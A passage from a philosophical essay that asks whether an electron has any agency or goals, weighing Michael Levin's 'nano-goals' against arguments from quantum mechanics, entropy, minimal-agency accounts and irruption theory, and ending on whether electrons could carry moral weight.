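Levin himself gives an apparent example of zero agency. A thermos keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but he says we don't credit it with knowing which to do, because no model of "thermos cognition" improves on basic thermodynamics for explaining what a thermos does or for building a better one. If the value of such a model determines how much agency a system has, a thermos seems to have none.

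Levin could reply that the example is about knowledge, not goals. The soup in the thermos slowly approaches room temperature without anyone arranging it, just as the roller coaster goes downhill without anyone pushing it, so the soup could have a nano-goal. This removes the apparent contradiction but leaves open what the nano-goal is for. If a nano-goal has to improve prediction or control, the soup doesn't qualify, because "it wants to reach room temperature" predicts less than an equation for how fast soup cools. If everything has a nano-goal because it obeys the laws of physics, no experiment could show that something lacks one. That would be hard to reconcile with Levin's remark that people can't decide without experiments that there is "a spirit under every rock".

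In *Michael Levin*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levin suggests another answer. He says we call systems "physics" when they seem to suit "a very simple, low agency kind of model". On this view, a thermos is at the bottom of the scale but still on it. The difference between being at the bottom and having no agency may be partly a matter of labels, like the British calling the ground floor of a building 0 and Americans calling it 1. It is more than that only if something distinguishes a system with the smallest amount of agency from one with none.

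Levin's best reply is that any verdict is provisional. Biologists usually assume that changing what a gene network does requires rewiring it. Yet studies have found that computer models of these networks can learn associations between stimuli, which suggests that doctors might one day train real gene networks with timed doses of drugs. Someone who had declared the networks' capacity for learning to be zero would have been wrong, and might have missed a treatment.

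This is a strong reason to test systems that look simple, but it doesn't show that every test will find something. A test of an electron probably won't. A trained electron would have to differ from an untrained one in some way, and electrons can differ only in their motion and the direction of their spin.

### Free and bound electrons

How goal-directed an electron is depends on where it is. If light raises the electron in a hydrogen atom from the lowest energy level to the next, it usually drops back within about two billionths of a second and gives off light. It drops back each time this happens, so the lowest level is an attractor. Like the marble, the electron loses energy to its surroundings, in this case the electromagnetic field.

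An electron that interacts with nothing has no attractor. Quantum mechanics represents its state by a vector, and the overlap ⟨φ|ψ⟩ of two states measures how alike they are. Its size is 1 if the states are the same and 0 if a measurement could tell them apart with certainty. The state of an isolated system changes by a transformation U that leaves every overlap as it was:

$$\langle U\varphi|U\psi\rangle=\langle\varphi|\psi\rangle$$

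Two electrons that start in different states therefore never become more alike. Liouville's theorem plays the same role for frictionless motion as this result does for quantum mechanics. The isolated electron has zero goal-directedness, even though it obeys the laws of physics.

### Freedom without a goal

Indeterminacy might give the electron some basis for agency that least action doesn't. The best-known argument for taking this possibility seriously is the "free will theorem" of the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen. They proved that if earlier events don't determine which measurement an experimenter makes, then earlier events don't determine how certain particles respond to it either.

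The proof uses two particles of a type called spin-1, prepared together and then sent far apart. It relies on three assumptions:

- If someone measures the square of a particle's spin along three perpendicular directions, the results are always two 1s and one 0.
- If both experimenters measure along the same direction, their results match.
- Neither experimenter's choice can affect the other's result, because no signal could travel between them in time.

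Suppose that the past did determine the responses. A particle's answer for a given direction must match its distant twin's, and the twin's answer can't depend on which other two directions the first experimenter chose. So the answer for each direction must be the same whichever other directions go with it. The past would then have assigned a 1 or a 0 to every direction in space, with exactly one 0 in every perpendicular set of three. But Kochen and Ernst Specker had already proved that no such assignment is possible. (An electron has spin ½, so this proof doesn't apply to its spin directly, but Bell's theorem leads to a similar conclusion for pairs of electrons.)

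"Free" here means only that earlier events don't determine the result, so the theorem doesn't show that particles share in whatever freedom people have. It would work equally well if a radioactive source set the measurements, provided that the past didn't determine the source's behaviour. The premise therefore doesn't involve anything that makes an experimenter an agent.

Indeterminacy alone doesn't give an electron control. If an electron's spin points sideways and someone measures it vertically, the result is "up" half the time. The odds don't change when "up" would be useful for something, or after a long run of "down". The unsteered random walker was also free in this sense if nothing determined its steps, but it had no goal. *Agent Choice via Quantum Flux in Living Systems* (Kastner, 2026) uses quantum states to make room for choices that physical laws don't fix in advance, but it attributes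 those choices to organisms.

### Memory, entropy and models

Several physical accounts of agency suggest that an electron falls below the minimum for agency. The physicist Carlo Rovelli links agency to memory and to the growth of entropy. A footprint, for example, can serve as a memory of a step because the sand turns the energy of the step into heat. If the sand lost no energy, it would keep moving and the print would not last. An act also leaves traces only afterwards, so growing entropy could explain why agents affect the future but not the past. The entropy of an isolated electron never changes, so by this standard the electron can neither keep a lasting record nor act.

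Rovelli's threshold for agency may still be very low. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, quote him as saying that agency is "simply a situation where scale separation does not hold", meaning that tiny events have large effects. A Geiger counter seems to qualify as an agent, because a single decaying nucleus can make it click. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, class his account as a weak one that makes every interacting system an agent.

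They want an account between this and those that require consciousness. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings in preparation for further interaction. A minimal model only has to sort outside input into categories. The system has a minimal norm if it uses the model to guide what it does next. More complex agents have feedback between their models. At the next level, agents take account of stored patterns, and at the highest level they simulate situations that haven't occurred.

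Barzegar and colleagues conclude that an elementary particle can't be an agent, because it has no parts with which to organise information, but that four electrons together might be one. They describe an "agency threshold", above which agency comes in degrees. In a footnote, however, they allow that a single electron could in principle qualify as an agent if it could categorise its surroundings using its position and spin.

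Known physics makes the footnote more plausible than it sounds. A magnetic field at right angles to an electron's spin rotates the spin at a steady rate. In a field about twenty times as strong as the Earth's, a half turn takes about 18 billionths of a second. A second, uneven field can then send the electron up or down depending on which way its spin points. (In practice, physicists do this with silver atoms, whose magnetism comes mainly from one electron.) The spin carries information about how long the electron spent in the first field and affects where it goes next, so it is a memory by the definition used here, though a fragile one. The spin also seems to sort the electron's past into two categories that affect its next interaction.

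If this counts as modelling, their account doesn't exclude the electron. If it doesn't count, the most likely reason is that a model should be able to be wrong, and nothing about the spin would be a mistake. But that requires a standard of correctness, which is more than the minimal norm they ask for. Their threshold also depends on how a system is described, since they would count an atom as a possible agent when they regard it as a collection of particles, but not as a single unit.

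### Why a quantum agent couldn't deliberate

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Emily Adlam, Kelvin McQueen and Mordecai Waegell set a much higher standard for agency. An agent must build a model of its world, use it to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably take the best one. They ask whether a system could do this if it always evolved like the isolated electron, undisturbed by measurements or its surroundings.

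The main obstacle is that such a system can't copy an unknown state. Suppose that U could copy any state onto a blank one, b, so that U turns ψb into ψψ and φb into φφ. The overlap of the two starting states is ⟨φ|ψ⟩, since the blanks are identical. The overlap of the results is ⟨φ|ψ⟩². Because U preserves overlaps,

$$\langle\varphi|\psi\rangle=\langle\varphi|\psi\rangle^2$$

and the only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. So U can copy two states only if they are identical or perfectly distinguishable. This is the no-cloning theorem.

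The theorem is an obstacle to the first condition because building a model means copying information from the surroundings. It also affects the second, because comparing acts requires several copies of the model. For example, someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus imagines the same weather twice, once for each option. Adlam and colleagues consider letting the agent take states from its surroundings instead of copying them, but then the surroundings no longer contain what the model is supposed to represent.

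Imperfect copies are possible, but they get worse as the number of options grows. The best machine for copying an arbitrary unknown spin makes two copies that each pass a test for the original state 5 times out of 6. If it makes five, each passes only 11 times out of 15, while a random spin would pass half the time. Adlam and colleagues conclude that no scheme of this kind is accurate and general enough to support reliable action.

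Even unlimited perfect copies wouldn't be enough, because quantum evolution is linear. Suppose a device moves left when its model is in state 0 and right when it is in state 1. If the model is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, linearity puts the device into a superposition of moving left and moving right, so it hasn't chosen either. Adlam and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that no such system can compare its simulations and reliably carry out the best act.

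People avoid these limits because their surroundings interact with them constantly. This makes large objects settle into a set of alternatives that are almost perfectly distinguishable and can therefore be copied. So, on this argument, agents can consist entirely of quantum matter, but some of that matter must behave classically. Adlam and colleagues infer that a quantum computer could simulate an agent only with a lot of classical resources.

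The argument gives a convincing reason why an isolated electron can't deliberate. But a thermostat doesn't deliberate either, and a bacterium probably doesn't, so the argument can't show that an electron has zero agency on a scale that places thermostats and bacteria above zero. Levin could accept the whole argument and still keep his claim about nano-goals.

### A difference that someone could measure

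The cognitive scientist Tom Froese offers a more direct test. When Michael Levin raises the question of how far down agency goes, in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Tom Froese and Michael Levin discuss Tom's Irruption theory*, Froese says that ideally one would have a measure. In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese and colleagues propose a "participation criterion" for theories of goals, which requires that measurement could in principle distinguish behaviour directed towards an end from behaviour that isn't. The criterion also requires that the difference not rest on physical factors that already have a sufficient explanation of their own.

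One theory holds that systems have the goal of producing entropy as fast as possible. Critics object that the theory identifies this goal with a universal tendency, so having the goal has no effect of its own. The same objection applies to the claim that an electron has the goal of obeying the least-action principle. All electrons obey it in the same sense, so an experimenter has no electron without the goal to use as a comparison.

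Froese proposes that an organism's goals show up as extra unpredictability in its body. An electron has little room for this. Measuring its spin at right angles to the direction the spin points gives two equally likely results, so the outcome can't become less predictable. Measuring along that direction gives a single certain result according to quantum mechanics, so any extra unpredictability would contradict the theory. Physicists know of no such deviation.

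The second half of the criterion is too strict, though. A thermostat is easy to tell from a jammed heater when the weather changes, but its circuit fully explains the difference, so it fails the criterion. The bacterium's swimming might well fail for the same reason. In a related paper, *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami accept that no theory on which living things are fully deterministic could meet the criterion. But if a climber's wanting to reach the top is itself a process in his brain, explaining that process doesn't mean the wanting has no effect.

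The first half is enough to separate the cases. Thermostats and bacteria behave measurably differently from similar systems without their control loops. An electron in an atom, unlike a free one, returns to its lowest energy level, so it belongs with the marble. No one has proposed a measurement that would show what difference a goal makes to a free electron.

### Would an electron matter?

In most contexts, it makes no difference whether an electron has no agency or an immeasurably small amount, but it may matter in ethics. Levin regards sentience as fundamentally tied to goal-directed activity. If he is right about this and about goals in physics, electrons may have some faint form of experience, and some people would conclude that they matter morally. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has taken seriously the possibility of suffering in fundamental physics.

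If electrons matter even slightly, together they could matter more than people do. A human body contains about 2 × 10²⁸ electrons. If each one mattered 10⁻²⁸ times as much as a person, the electrons in someone's body would together matter twice as much as that person. Even a much smaller weight could add up to a large total, because the universe contains vastly more electrons than any one body. A one-in-a-million chance that each electron matters this much would still give the universe's electrons an enormous expected weight. We can avoid this conclusion only by giving electrons a weight of exactly zero or by refusing to add up tiny amounts in this way.

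The nano-goal in particular seems to give an electron no moral weight, because a thing has interests only if it can fare better or worse. If an electron's goal is to obey the least-action principle, then like the thrown ball, it could never fail, so nobody could help or harm it. If its goal is to follow an energy gradient, people could frustrate it, but then a book on a shelf is also frustrated because it can't fall. Someone might accept that the book is frustrated, but they would need a theory of experience to support the claim, because physics provides no evidence for it.

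Levin thinks that scientists' fear of attributing too much to simple systems does ethical as well as medical harm, and that engineers will soon make beings that don't closely resemble anything that evolved. One of his examples is a robot run partly by cultured human brain cells. Someone deciding how to treat such a robot could at least find out whether it learns, what it avoids and how hard it works to avoid those things.
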